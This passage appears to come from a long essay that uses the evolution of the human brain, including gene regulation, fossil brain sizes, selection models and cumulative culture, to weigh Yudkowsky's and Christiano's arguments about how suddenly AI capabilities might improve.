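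Other changes affect the switches that turn genes on and off. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed during most of mammalian evolution and then changed a lot in the human line. Franchini and Pollard put the number at nearly 2,700. In an experiment they discuss, Boyd and colleagues narrowed the list to 106 regions that looked like active switches in the developing brain, tested six in mice and found that three worked in the cortex. Boyd's team then focused on one, HARE5, whose human version turned on a test gene more strongly and widely than the chimpanzee version. When they attached the human version to a mouse gene involved in brain growth, the progenitors divided faster and the mice developed a larger cortex.

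That is a striking result for a sequence with only ten human-specific changes, but Franchini and Pollard interpret it cautiously. The two groups of mice carried extra copies of the growth gene, possibly in different numbers. Chimpanzees have six changes of their own in the region, which might account for some of the difference. As of 2015, nobody had shown that the growth gene is more active in human brains than in chimpanzee brains, or tested whether the altered mice were cleverer as adults.

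These experiments make it plausible that a short stretch of DNA could have a large effect on anatomy. The genome directs growth, and small changes in growth compound as cells divide. If each progenitor cell produced the same number of neurons, going from 28 billion neurons to 86 billion would take only about 1.6 extra rounds of progenitor doubling.

The number of DNA differences doesn't necessarily measure the size of the design change. Humans and chimpanzees differ at millions of places in the genome, and many of those differences probably do nothing. Even a rapid burst of changes may not be a sign of selection. Franchini and Pollard mention one accelerated region, active in the developing limbs, whose pattern of changes looks more like a by-product of how cells repair and copy DNA. Similarly, mice and humans have roughly the same number of genes, 20,000 to 25,000, but that doesn't mean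 a mouse brain has nearly all of the human brain's design features.

The argument about AI depends more on how hard the change was to find, which a count of DNA letters does not measure. A programmer can spend a week looking for a fault that takes one character to fix. Conversely, thousands of small changes might each be easy to find if each one helps a little. Even if Yudkowsky is right about adding "not too many genes", that would be little evidence of how much work an engineer would need to do.

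Nobody knows how many changes it took, either. Changeux and colleagues suggest that a few regulatory events might have been enough, but they find no "smoking gun" among the genes that differ. They also take seriously the possibility that very large numbers of genes contribute to the brain's wiring. The known changes show that some of the steps were short, but not how many steps there were.

### The fossil record

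Fossil skulls show some of the brain sizes between those of apes and humans, because the space inside a skull gives a fair estimate of the brain's volume.

| Hominin | Approximate date | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | 7 million years ago | 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | 3 million years ago | 410–450 ml |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 million years ago | 600–640 ml |
| *Homo erectus* | From 2 million years ago | 900–1,040 ml |
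| *Homo sapiens*, late Paleolithic | Tens of thousands of years ago | 1,500 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | Present | 1,350 ml |

The figures for the earliest hominins and for late Paleolithic humans come from the review *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), and most of the rest from Pittella. Not all later hominins had larger brains. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) describes *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago with a brain of around 430 ml. It was about a metre tall and made sophisticated tools. A hominin with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's could evidently do things that no chimpanzee does, which is some of the best evidence that the brain's organization mattered as well as its size.

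The table doesn't show how the brain got from one size to the next. Brains might have grown in short bursts when new species appeared and stayed much the same size in between, or they might have grown gradually within each species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, using 285 fossil brain volumes. Many fossils have uncertain dates, and experts disagree about which species some of them belong to, so the team built 1,000 versions of the dataset. Each version had a different plausible set of dates, body weights and species labels for the disputed fossils, and the team analyzed each version using a different plausible family tree.

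Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew relative to body size within species, while differences in brain size between species were associated with differences in body size. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not help predict its brain size. Brains also grew faster in later species. They barely changed in *Australopithecus africanus* and changed fastest in Neanderthals. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had already found an accelerating trend by comparing species. Püschel and colleagues think this acceleration would fit a feedback loop between larger brains and something like language, technology or social life.

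The result is open to doubt. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no matching body weight, so the team drew one from the known range for the species. Other ways of filling the gaps gave much the same answer. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding periods without growth "remarkably often", both within regions and across the whole Old World.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, suggests that experts disagree partly because the pattern of growth depends on how specimens are grouped by age. He combined 14 earlier studies into a single series of 233 specimens covering 3.19 million years. When he grouped them into intervals of 100,000 years, brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, paused until 0.7 million and grew again until about 10,000 years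 ago. With intervals of 50,000 years, the two periods of growth look no different from random drift. With intervals of 200,000 years, the pauses look like drift and the growth looks steady. A single line fitted to all the points shows continuous growth.

Gingerich chose 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations at 25 years each, because the dates of the fossils are uncertain by about that much. There are too many intermediate skulls for an ape's brain to have become a human's in a single leap, but growth could still have come in bursts lasting a few thousand generations. Such bursts might matter a good deal to the question of how suddenly a mind can improve.

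### How fast is fast?

Gingerich's 3.19 million years come to about 127,600 generations. Over that time the average brain grew by roughly 0.001% per generation, far too little to notice. But he infers that average brain size typically shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations, or around 1.5%, from one generation to the next. This is almost exactly the typical rate in field studies of living animals. Nearly all of these shifts cancelled out. If all of them had been upward, the whole increase would have taken 87 generations, or a little over 2,000 years.

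No real population could sustain that, but the calculation supports Yudkowsky's point from 2013 that evolution could have enlarged the brain much sooner if that had been enough to make a human. It also suggests that something limited brain size for most of three million years, and this need not have been a lack of better algorithms. Food may have been too scarce, or intelligence not yet useful enough, for a larger brain to be a net advantage.

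Whether the expansion of hominin brains was fast depends on how time is measured. Animals have had brains for about 600 million years, and the expansion took up about 0.5% of that. If the history of brains were squeezed into the 70 years or so since AI research began, the expansion would last about four and a half months, which sounds like a fast takeoff. But it took more than 100,000 generations of selection. If a generation corresponds to an AI developer training a new model, the expansion was not sudden.

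Yudkowsky's own conversion between evolutionary and AI timescales has the same problem. In the September conversation he compared the last 10,000 years, in which people went from farming to building AI, to the final month, or possibly the final hour, before an AI becomes great at improving itself. If all of brain history is compressed into 70 years, those 10,000 years become about ten hours. If the hominin expansion alone corresponds to a decade of AI work, they become 11 days. He said it made little difference whether the answer was an hour or a month, but several years would make a large difference, and biology gives no conversion rate that rules that out. A generation of apes doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of engineering effort. The conversion also depends on what natural selection favored in each generation, which differs from what AI developers reward.

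### What biology supports

The biology is good evidence for a modest version of "small change, large effect". Humans build nuclear power plants with brains that have about three times as many neurons as an ape's and are made of much the same parts, so human intelligence did not require a new kind of brain. Anyone who thinks that every large gain in ability needs an equally large change in design has to account for this case, and Yudkowsky is right to emphasize it.

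Although the step from ape to human brains looks small, it involved changes in size, wiring and the pace of development, through an unknown number of mutations. The scaling evidence makes the step look small partly because, on that evidence, an important part of the brain's design dates from much earlier primates. An engineer starting from scratch would have to find that part too.

The evidence for a sudden change in the brain is weak. Many species with intermediate brains lived successfully for hundreds of thousands of years. Human life changed most abruptly in the last 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, and brains shrank slightly over that period. People with brains at least as large as ours had already lived for tens of thousands of years without farms or writing. A change in brain size can't explain why farming and writing appeared when they did, so at least part of the change in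 human life must have come from something that accumulated outside the brain.

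## Christiano's reply that evolution was not selecting for intelligence

Christiano accepts that a modest change to an ape's brain had enormous consequences, and he offers a possible explanation for why nothing similar had happened earlier. If natural selection only weakly favored technical ability in apes, easy improvements in that ability could have gone unused for millions of years. Their eventual arrival would look sudden, but it would be better evidence of what selection favored than of how hard it is to improve a mind.

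In a passage of his 2018 essay that Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano says that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. He grants that a chimpanzee's ordinary tasks overlap with these abilities, and says the overlap is the only reason evolution eventually produced humans. People often shorten his argument to the claim that evolution was not selecting for intelligence, which is broader and probably false of hominins.

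### The 2018 passage

Christiano's argument rests on the general claim that continued optimization for one quantity usually improves it gradually, because easy gains are soon used up. Other quantities can change abruptly as side effects. Christiano says this happens all the time in human technology. If furniture makers compete on price, for instance, a switch to cheaper glue might unintentionally make every new table far more flammable within a year.

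Natural selection adapted chimpanzees to their own way of life. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at designing tools would have gained little from that skill, so simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology could easily have failed to evolve.

A skill that used to be useless may also become useful as an animal and its surroundings change, and Christiano thinks this can happen very quickly. He expects nothing analogous to happen to AI projects. Ngo looked for other cases in which evolution had missed an important leap, and considered invasive species and runaway sexual selection, in which a mating preference and the trait it favours drive each other to extremes. He decided that both were better described as changes in the objective than as a species quickly getting fitter in a fixed environment. They therefore illustrate the change Christiano describes better than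 they illustrate a missed leap.

Christiano anticipates the objection that selection always rewards fitness, and that human fitness seems to have leapt, since humans have taken over the world. He answers that selection cannot identify which skills will matter to an animal's distant descendants, so even an ability that would eventually let them take over the world is not favoured until it helps somebody now. He also says that human intelligence is far better for groups than for the individuals on whom selection acts. If one woman invents a better way to store grain and her whole village copies it, everyone may raise more children, but her genes gain little advantage over her neighbours'. In Christiano's view, individuals "barely benefit at all" from passing knowledge on to the next generation.

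That last claim seems too strong. Parents teach their own children, who carry half of their genes. Ngo points out that many altruistic behaviours have overcome the same obstacle, for example by starting among relatives and spreading from there. Chimpanzees show some altruism too. If early forms of culture would have been even more useful to them, it is hard to see why they didn't develop any.

Christiano concludes that human evolution may have lacked optimization for performance, which is what makes progress continuous. People will build AI to be useful, so he expects its usefulness to increase much more evenly. In a passage of the essay that he and Yudkowsky discuss in their September log, he compares this with the rival explanation that intelligence is very unlike other technologies. He finds his own explanation more parsimonious, and says its plausibility limits how much anyone should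 learn about the nature of intelligence from the human case.

### A toy model

A small calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose an ape's fitness is s + k·t, where s is its skill at ordinary survival, t is its technical skill, and k is how much a unit of technical skill adds to fitness in the ape's present way of life. At the start, s is 100 and t is 10. Three mutations can occur, each of which doubles t and lowers s by 1, perhaps because the extra brain tissue uses energy that the body needs elsewhere.

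| Mutations | s | t | Fitness if k = 0.02 | Fitness if k = 0.05 | Fitness if k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 100.2 | 100.5 | 103 |
| One | 99 | 20 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 105 |
| Two | 98 | 40 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 110 |
| Three | 97 | 80 | 98.6 | 101.0 | 121 |

When k is 0.02, the first mutation raises fitness by 0.2 through its benefits but lowers it by 1 through its drawbacks, so selection removes it. The second and third would also lower fitness on balance, even in an ape that already had the others. The apes can stay at a technical skill of 10 for millions of years, while the mutations that would take them to 80 keep appearing and selection keeps removing them.

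If the apes' way of life then changes and k rises to 0.3, all three mutations increase fitness. Fitness rises about 17%, from 103 to 121, while technical skill rises eightfold. Anyone who measured only technical skill would see a long flat line followed by a jump.

The three mutations have advantages of 1.9%, 4.8% and 10%. By the population-genetics formula that Yudkowsky used in 2013, they would take about 1,350, 550 and 260 generations to spread one after another among 500,000 apes, or about 54,000 years in total at 25 years per generation. This estimate leaves out the wait for each mutation to appear in an animal whose descendants don't die out by bad luck. Even with that wait, the whole change could take a tiny fraction of the time that the apes had spent without changing.

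The way of life doesn't have to change suddenly. The first mutation has a net benefit once k passes 0.1, and by doubling technical skill it doubles the benefit of the next one. If k rises slowly from 0.09 to 0.11, all three become beneficial.

The middle column of fitness values shows why selection's lack of foresight matters. At k = 0.05, an ape with all three mutations is fitter than one with none. But an ape with only the first mutation, or with two, is less fit than one with none, so selection never gets to the third. A breeder who understood the mutations would accept the temporary loss of fitness to get all three.

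Christiano's point about groups also fits here. Suppose the ape with the technical skill keeps only a tenth of the benefit and its companions get the rest. The skill may be worth 0.3 per unit to the group, but the k that determines whether the mutation spreads is only about 0.03, and all three doublings are lost.

A designer who had valued technical skill from the start would have taken each doubling as soon as it became available. If the three doublings had become available a million years apart, technical skill would have climbed to 20, 40 and 80 over two million years. Selection instead left them as an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that go unused until something makes them worth taking. Christiano similarly argues that if an AI's ability to learn anything given time is incredibly helpful, the designers of early AI systems will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it as early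 as possible.

### What the toy model leaves open

The model favours Christiano because it treats each doubling of technical skill as a separate discovery. Suppose a single mutation instead multiplied technical skill by eight and reduced survival skill by three units. Selection would still act against it at k = 0.02 and for it at k = 0.3, and the outcome for the apes would be the same. But the designer's curve would also jump when the mutation was found.

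Yudkowsky's position is closer to this second version. In his September commentary he says that evolution did not first produce creatures that generalized 95% as well as humans for 10% of the impact. He attributes this to how the underlying cognitive technology works, not to evolution optimizing for something else. He also describes *Homo erectus* as "a slightly worse human". If that is right, an intermediate mind did exist and had little effect on the world. Christiano can reply that nothing had selected *Homo erectus* for its effect on the world. Settling this would require knowing what a hominin of that period would have been like if selection had favoured technology all along, which we can't learn from fossils. We may not even be able to tell three quick steps from one in the fossil record, because the dates of many skulls are uncertain by more than the 54,000 years that the three steps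 would take.

The model also assumes that its designer wants technical skill for its own sake, but an AI company wants a system that people will pay for. If technical skill is of little use to anyone until an animal also has enough memory, planning and social skill, a designer who cares about usefulness would pass over the early doublings just as selection did. Usefulness would then jump for the designer too.

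Ngo's criticism of the passage depends on this distinction. He asks why chimpanzees never developed cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching to anything like the human level, and gives rough odds on which explanation matters most. He assigns 40% to the possibility that such skills aren't very useful to a species whose other abilities are below the human level, 45% to the possibility that selection did not directly favour them, and 15% to the possibility that they are too complex for such a species to acquire. Christiano's reply requires the second explanation. Under either of the others, AI's abilities might still advance rapidly once certain prerequisites were in place, even if people had aimed for useful AI from the beginning.

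Ngo gives the second explanation relatively high odds because he finds it fairly plausible that chimpanzees would acquire useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection. This thought experiment suits the question well, since breeders could select for cultural skill directly, which Christiano says evolution did not do. But nobody has done the experiment, and few people have a basis for predicting its result.

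Ngo thought there was only a 50% chance that some simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. A commenter, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, replied that of course such changes exist, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. The only exception the commenter allows is a freak mutation that altered 50 things at once, all of them necessary. The commenter seems right if "simple" means that selection could produce the result in a few million years. But this doesn't show that any single change would have been enough, or that an engineer would have found the right ones easily.

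### The 2021 restatement

When the subject came up again on 4 November 2021, Yudkowsky tried to restate Christiano's position. As he understood it, evolution is much stupider than a human investor. If people had been running the genomes, they would have copied whatever succeeded, and hominin brains would have developed among many competitors. The two then discussed whether Christiano needed to explain the human case away at all. Christiano said he did not see why he should, and asked Yudkowsky to name a property of human evolution that fitted one view of AI and not the other. If the property was that humans are good at science and chimpanzees are not, he said, he would answer that "evolution was not selecting us to be good at science".

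On its own, that sentence explains why chimpanzees are bad at science better than it explains why humans are good at it, since by Christiano's account evolution was not selecting either species for science. The 2018 version explains human ability by the overlap between science and whatever evolution did select for. Without that overlap, the restatement leaves human ability at science as a coincidence.

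Christiano also predicted that AI systems will be good at science using far fewer resources than humans or chimpanzees. In his view, selection shaped the human brain mostly for other purposes, so a system built for science should need less. Yudkowsky had said something compatible in September, when he called chimpanzees "insanely complicated" and expected people to build AGI long before they tried to build anything that complex. Both think the brain is a poor guide to how much machinery science requires, but they disagree about how sharply ability will rise once somebody has the right machinery.

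Christiano also objected when Yudkowsky said that humans had won with zero competitors. He preferred to say that the competitors were tens of millions of years behind. He said this was a reasonable gap when genes had to do all the improving, but is a long time now that they don't. A lead that looks absolute to us may therefore have been ordinary for the process that produced it. We still can't infer from this how large an ordinary lead between AI projects will be.

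If chimpanzees are bad at science because selection did not reward it, as Christiano argues, the human advantage should be smaller on tasks that selection did reward in chimpanzees. Informal evidence fits this prediction. Christiano said that humans and chimpanzees are practically the same compared with the rest of the animal kingdom, and that chimpanzee brains are almost as good at controlling a body. Yudkowsky remarked that wrestling a chimpanzee unarmed is well known to be a bad idea. But Yudkowsky's theory predicts the same pattern, because he expects a general mind to lose to specialists until it becomes very capable, so this evidence does little to distinguish the two views.

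### Whether selection rewarded intelligence

The plainest objection to the short version of Christiano's reply is that hominin brains grew large even though they used a lot of energy. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) puts the brain's share of the body's energy use at 20 to 25% in living people, compared with roughly 8 to 10% in other primates and 3 to 5% in most other mammals. Hominins could hardly have sustained this rising energy demand for millions of years unless their brains benefited them, which is the core of Yudkowsky's 2013 argument.

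Christiano can accept all of it. His claim is about chimpanzees, and specifically about science and technology, and he says explicitly that the rewards can shift. Perhaps k was low for the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and rose in the human lineage after the split. If so, his account predicts that the rewarded ability grew fairly steadily from then on. Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew gradually within hominin species, which fits this prediction reasonably well.

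Yudkowsky doesn't claim that selection rewarded science either, only tasks like making handaxes and outwitting rivals. The two men therefore disagree less about the biology than their argument suggests. Both believe that hominins became intelligent for reasons that had nothing to do with nuclear physics, and that the same brains later turned out to be good at it. Yudkowsky sees this as evidence that abilities generalize widely, while Christiano sees it as common behavior for a quantity that selection wasn't rewarding.

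In the November conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano had one real disagreement, about whether a modest amount of intelligence is very useful. Yudkowsky said Christiano's model required hominins to be great at various things, and "Super Profitable", long before they invented agriculture. Christiano doubted that small amounts of intelligence are so useless. He answered that the brains people use for research are similar to the ones they use to control their bodies, and that with mild evolutionary pressure humans would also excel at the particular tasks that other animals' brains are built for. He thought brains make people only a tiny bit faster, though.

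He and Yudkowsky agree on that last point, so running is a poor test of what a little intelligence is worth. The energy figures provide a better test. Each enlargement of the brain had to bring in enough food, safety or offspring at the time to make up for the energy it used, so intermediate amounts of intelligence were clearly valuable to the hominins that had them. This is some evidence against the idea that general intelligence is unimpressive until there is a great deal of it, but it doesn't refute the idea, because an ability can help a small population of foragers enough to justify the energy it uses and still have no visible effect on the planet.

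The rewards could also have changed without technical skill becoming any more valuable. Luppi and colleagues describe the "expensive tissue" hypothesis, on which great apes' brains are still limited because neurons need a lot of energy and raw food yields little. Richer foods, and later cooking, would have eased that limit. In the toy model, this lowers the penalty for each mutation. If the penalty falls from 1 unit to 0.1, the first doubling is a net gain even at k = 0.02, where it adds 0.2. An observer would see the same leap in technical skill and might wrongly conclude that selection had started to favour technology.

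The late arrival of farming, writing and science is harder for Christiano to explain. Hominins made tools long before *Homo sapiens*, so selection presumably already favored some technical skill by then. If so, technical skill should have risen steadily from that point, instead of rising sharply only recently.

### Growing a brain without selecting for it

A mathematical model from evolutionary biology seems at first to support even the short version of Christiano's reply. In 2018, González-Forero and Gardner used it to compare the ecological and social pressures that might have enlarged the brain. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) summarises and extends that work and reports that the brain can reach human size with no direct selection for brain size.

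The model follows females through life. At each age, a female has a limited amount of energy for maintaining and growing her brain, her ovarian follicles and the rest of her body. A kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year to maintain, compared with 30 for ordinary body tissue and 2,697 for follicles. The brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, and she uses those skills to get more energy. Her genes control how much effort goes into growing each kind of tissue at each age.

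In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female faces four kinds of challenge in getting energy. She may forage alone, forage with a partner, compete with another individual, or join a partner in competing with another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mixture of challenges and looked for the brain and body sizes at which evolution would settle. They reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, and less accurately those of *Australopithecus afarensis*, by changing only the mixture and how well skills converted into energy.

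In the model, difficult foraging favoured large brains. Cooperation worked against them, because an individual could rely on her partner's brain instead of spending energy on growing her own. Competition could start an arms race in brain size, but large brains needed too much energy for this to produce stable brains and bodies of human size. Even with difficult foraging, brains reached human size only if the returns to learning diminished weakly, so that an already skilled individual still gained a good deal from learning more. The paper suggests that culture could have this effect by giving skilled individuals more accumulated knowledge to learn from, but the model doesn't represent culture explicitly.

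This last condition also gives some support to Yudkowsky, who argued in 2013 that the returns on cognitive investment had not fallen off steeply among hominins. The model is independent of his argument, and it can't produce a human brain if the returns to learning fall off steeply. The match is loose, because the model concerns learned skills and energy rather than neurons and problem-solving.

The 2024 version of the analysis simulates the path evolution would take, as well as the endpoint found in the 2018 version. González-Forero first lets an australopithecine-sized population evolve under the conditions that suit *A. afarensis*, then switches to those that suit *Homo sapiens*, with much more solitary foraging, much less cooperation and weakly diminishing returns to learning. Brains immediately grow to about the size of *Homo habilis*'s with no genetic change, because the same genes build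 a different body under the new conditions. The adult brain then evolves from around 0.6 kilograms to 1.3, the body from about 30 kilograms to 50, and skill from about 2 terabytes to 4. If each new mutation takes 500 generations of 23 years to spread, 300 steps of the simulation represent 3.4 million years.

To find the cause, González-Forero separates direct selection from total selection. Direct selection on a trait is how changing that trait affects fitness when every other trait stays the same. Total selection also includes the consequences that follow as the body develops. In the model, fertility depends only on the number of follicles, and the chance of survival is constant, so there is direct selection only for follicles. The brain expands because genes that enlarge it also tend to produce more follicles late in life, though fewer early on. Presumably a female who spends energy on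 her brain when young recovers it later through her skills. When González-Forero sets the genetic correlation between brain and follicles to zero, the brain stops evolving.

The absence of direct selection follows from how the model defines fitness and doesn't show that selection was indifferent to intelligence. No animal leaves more offspring merely because its brain is heavy, and the model counts everything a brain does for its owner as an indirect effect. Total selection, which is selection in the everyday sense, includes those effects and initially favours larger brains at every age.

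Similarly, if a company paid its staff only for sales, but knowing the product led to sales, the staff would still study the product. It would be odd to say that the company's incentives had nothing to do with what they knew. Christiano's argument depends on the link between technical ability and offspring being weak, but González-Forero's result shows only that the link can be indirect.

The model supports Christiano's claim about shifting rewards. A population evolves from australopithecine brains to human ones when there are changes in how the animals get food and how much they gain from learning, even though the rule connecting follicles to fitness stays the same. But skill only doubles, roughly in step with the brain, which is nothing like the leap from handaxes to nuclear power plants.

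The result warrants caution for other reasons too. The simulated population reproduces by cloning and, under one plausible choice of settings, numbers 2.82 billion. Halving the interval at which the program updates an individual's age halves the speed of evolution, so the 3.4 million years should not be taken as a prediction. The simulated children also develop more slowly than real ones. With a different set of ancestral genes, the same *Homo sapiens* conditions produce an animal with no brain. González-Forero also cites an earlier study that concluded the opposite, that direct selection on brain size must have driven the expansion. That study assumed that selection on other traits did not matter and that the genetic links between traits stayed constant.

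González-Forero says the model shows how the human brain could have evolved but has not established why it did. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) proposes expressing each rival hypothesis as a model that predicts brain and body growth over a lifetime and over evolutionary time, then choosing between the models by how well they explain the data. This requires hundreds of thousands of runs, which would have taken about 800 years with the 2018 method. Each run took about three days with that method and takes about four minutes with the newer one.

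### Foraging, rivals and learning

Christiano's reply is weaker if hominin brains evolved mainly for skilled foraging, because selection would then have been rewarding something like technology, whereas outmanoeuvring rivals is much further from engineering. The González-Forero models favour foraging, and comparisons among living species lean the same way. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found consistent associations between primate brain size and ecological factors, particularly diet, and some evidence of a link with social life. In carnivores, home range size mattered most.

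*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* tested 11 possible influences on primate brains and found that body mass, the distance a species travels each day and its population density mattered. Distance is a rough measure of how demanding the search for food is, and density of how complicated social life is. Distance had a clear effect on the whole brain and on both of the regions studied, which are involved in planning and self-control. Density had a much weaker effect on the whole brain. It affected the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, about as much as distance did, but had no significant effect on the other region.

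These are correlations among living animals, so they can't show what drove the expansion in one extinct lineage. Monkeys that travel far for fruit also have little ability to make things. Still, the correlations make it less likely that hominin intelligence evolved purely for social competition and was useful for making things only by accident.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) offers a rival model in which culture drives the expansion of the brain. This model would be harder to reconcile with Christiano's reply, because accumulating culture is one of the abilities that he says chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for. He could still be right about chimpanzees, but in the human lineage, selection would have favoured that ability for much of the time that the brain was growing.

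## Culture as an alternative explanation of the human advantage

Cumulative culture is the obvious candidate for the part of the human advantage that built up outside the brain. It is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. If culture explains most of the advantage, it is unfair to compare a modern engineer with a chimpanzee, because the engineer relies on the work of thousands of earlier people, while the chimpanzee has little more than what it can work out for itself. A fairer comparison would be with a human who had grown up with nobody to learn from, and who would also be unable to build a nuclear power plant.

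Yudkowsky's inference from apes to AI depends on whether better brains produced the human advantage directly. If they did, a better AI might make a similar leap. But if the advantage came from a new way of preserving knowledge, AI might not make such a leap, because developers already train AI systems on much of what people have written down.

### Knowledge that no individual could invent

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading defender of the cultural explanation. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* states his position that raw intelligence is not why humans have succeeded. Marooned European explorers, for example, regularly starved where foragers had thrived for thousands of years.

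The explorers had ordinary human brains but lacked the local knowledge, which can be very hard to rediscover. Many varieties of cassava, a starchy root, release cyanide, and making them safe takes about ten steps. Someone who skips a step may notice nothing for a long time, because small doses of cyanide cause harm slowly. A clever newcomer might well drop the steps that seemed pointless, while a child who copies the adults prepares the root safely.

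Henrich also stresses how much of the living world people control, estimating that humans and their domesticated animals make up more than 98% of the mass of land vertebrates. Herding depends on skills that parents teach their children.

These examples show that intelligence isn't enough, but they don't show that it contributes little. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned skills such as engineering, because culture helps only an animal whose brain can absorb it. Many researchers therefore look for the human difference in the skills of cultural learning, such as imitation, teaching and inferring what others are thinking. The review *Beyond social learning* says that scientists began by asking how social learning differs between humans and their closest relatives, and argues that they could explain more by studying mechanisms at several levels.

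Hanson similarly describes inventions building on earlier ones. If human power comes from this accumulation, an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person would still be far from matching a civilization.

### How a small gain in retention becomes a large one

A simple model shows how a slight improvement in learning could transform a species. In the model, a community has a stock of useful knowledge, S. Each generation passes on a fraction r of the stock, loses the rest, and adds a fixed amount a of its own, so the next generation's stock is rS + a. The stock stops growing when the loss, (1 − r)S, equals the addition, a, which gives S = a/(1 − r).

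The table starts from no knowledge at all, with each generation adding one unit.

| Fraction retained | Final stock | Time to reach 90% of it, at 25 years per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 80 years |
| 90% | 10 | 550 years |
| 98% | 50 | 2,850 years |
| 99% | 100 | 5,700 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 57,500 years |

Raising retention from 50% to 51% increases the final stock by only 2%, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the stock. The effect takes a long time to appear, so anyone who studied the community a few generations after its learning improved would notice very little.

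More elaborate models support the same conclusion. A University of Oxford talk on cumulative culture describes models in which more accurate copying makes cultural traits more numerous and longer-lasting, which promotes further accumulation. In another model from the talk, teaching is more likely to evolve where knowledge accumulates. Teaching and cumulative culture may therefore have evolved together, each making the other more worthwhile.

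The model can also separate the effect of individual inventiveness from the effect of retention. Suppose apes discover one unit per generation and keep 50%, while humans discover two and keep 99%. The apes end up with 2 units and the humans with 200. If the humans kept only 50%, they would have 4, and if the apes kept 99%, they would have 100. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a hundredfold gap in achievement could accompany a twofold gap in individual inventiveness.

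However, the stock in the simple model grows fastest at the start and then levels off, whereas human technology has sped up. People use what they know to discover more. If each generation therefore also adds a fraction g of the existing stock S, the next generation has (r + g)S + a.

If two communities each retain 98% of their stock, but g is 1% in the first and 3% in the second, then r + g is 0.99 in the first, where the stock levels off at 100 units, and 1.01 in the second, where it never levels off. After 100 generations the communities have 63 and 170 units, and after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, they have 98 and 5,250.

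This is the same arithmetic as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, with r + g in place of k. The cultural explanation therefore does not refute his first premise. A small change in the brain that raised g by two percentage points would have had enormous consequences. But most of the gain would have come later, from the growing stock of knowledge, and an AI might not repeat that history.

### How large the individual gap is

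Christiano thinks the gap between individual humans and chimpanzees is huge but not mysterious. In the September log, he and his colleagues discuss his guess that the gap is roughly what the effect of brain size among humans would predict, "given modest adaptations for culture". He puts the predicted difference at about four standard deviations, which would make a chimpanzee comparable to a human with an IQ of 40.

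He doesn't show his working, but a rough calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that among people, brain size has a standard deviation of about 10% and a correlation of 0.3 with test scores. It takes about 13 increases of 10% to get from a chimpanzee's brain weight to a human's. Each increase predicts a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in test scores, so the total gain is about four standard deviations.

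That evening Shulman gave Yudkowsky a range of 0.3 to 0.4 for the correlation. At 0.4, the same calculation gives an IQ of about 20, so the estimate is sensitive to the correlation used. It also assumes that a trend among living people extends to a brain the size of an ape's, which Yudkowsky doubted. He said that many people with an IQ of 40 have suffered some kind of damage, so they aren't simply scaled-down versions of other people. Christiano granted that he was describing completely debilitating problems, but said he probably respected chimpanzees more than Yudkowsky did.

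Shulman's own account relied on more than brain size. He noted that the genetic correlation between brain size and cognitive ability was only 0.24 in one large study, so most of the genes that affect ability must work in other ways. Some might lengthen childhood, or make people more curious or more willing to follow a long chain of thought. He compared these differences to an AI model's size, the amount of experience it trains on and the rewards it receives. A longer childhood gives a brain more experience, and for humans much of that experience comes from other people. Shulman leaned towards this view but said the evidence did not settle it.

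Shulman had also changed Christiano's mind about whether a very large planet of chimpanzees could ever reach space. Christiano now thought they could not, but still attributed this to "domesticity and cultural issues rather than intelligence". By domesticity he presumably meant the ability to live and work peacefully in large groups. On this view, even a planet full of chimpanzees might never accumulate enough knowledge to get there.

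### How clever a species has to be

Yudkowsky also gives culture a role. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's September log, he says that the brain that made handaxes could build a nuclear plant only with "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". His examples are written language and science, which can spread far faster than genes. He also treats them as thresholds beyond which returns start to compound.

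He disagrees with the cultural explanation about how much intelligence each of these steps required. In the October log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how science would fare if everyone's IQ fell by 30 points. Yudkowsky said such a civilization might never build AGI. Ngo thought it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were only just clever enough. Yudkowsky answered that it was no coincidence, because if a less intelligent species could have done science, one would already be having this conversation.

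This argument works well for a species whose abilities were rising slowly. Such a species would start doing science soon after its cleverest members became able to, and everyone else would still find it very hard. In the growth model, r + g would have only just passed 1. Yudkowsky adds that if only the least intelligent tenth of humanity had existed, it might have taken a very long time to invent science, or might never have invented it.

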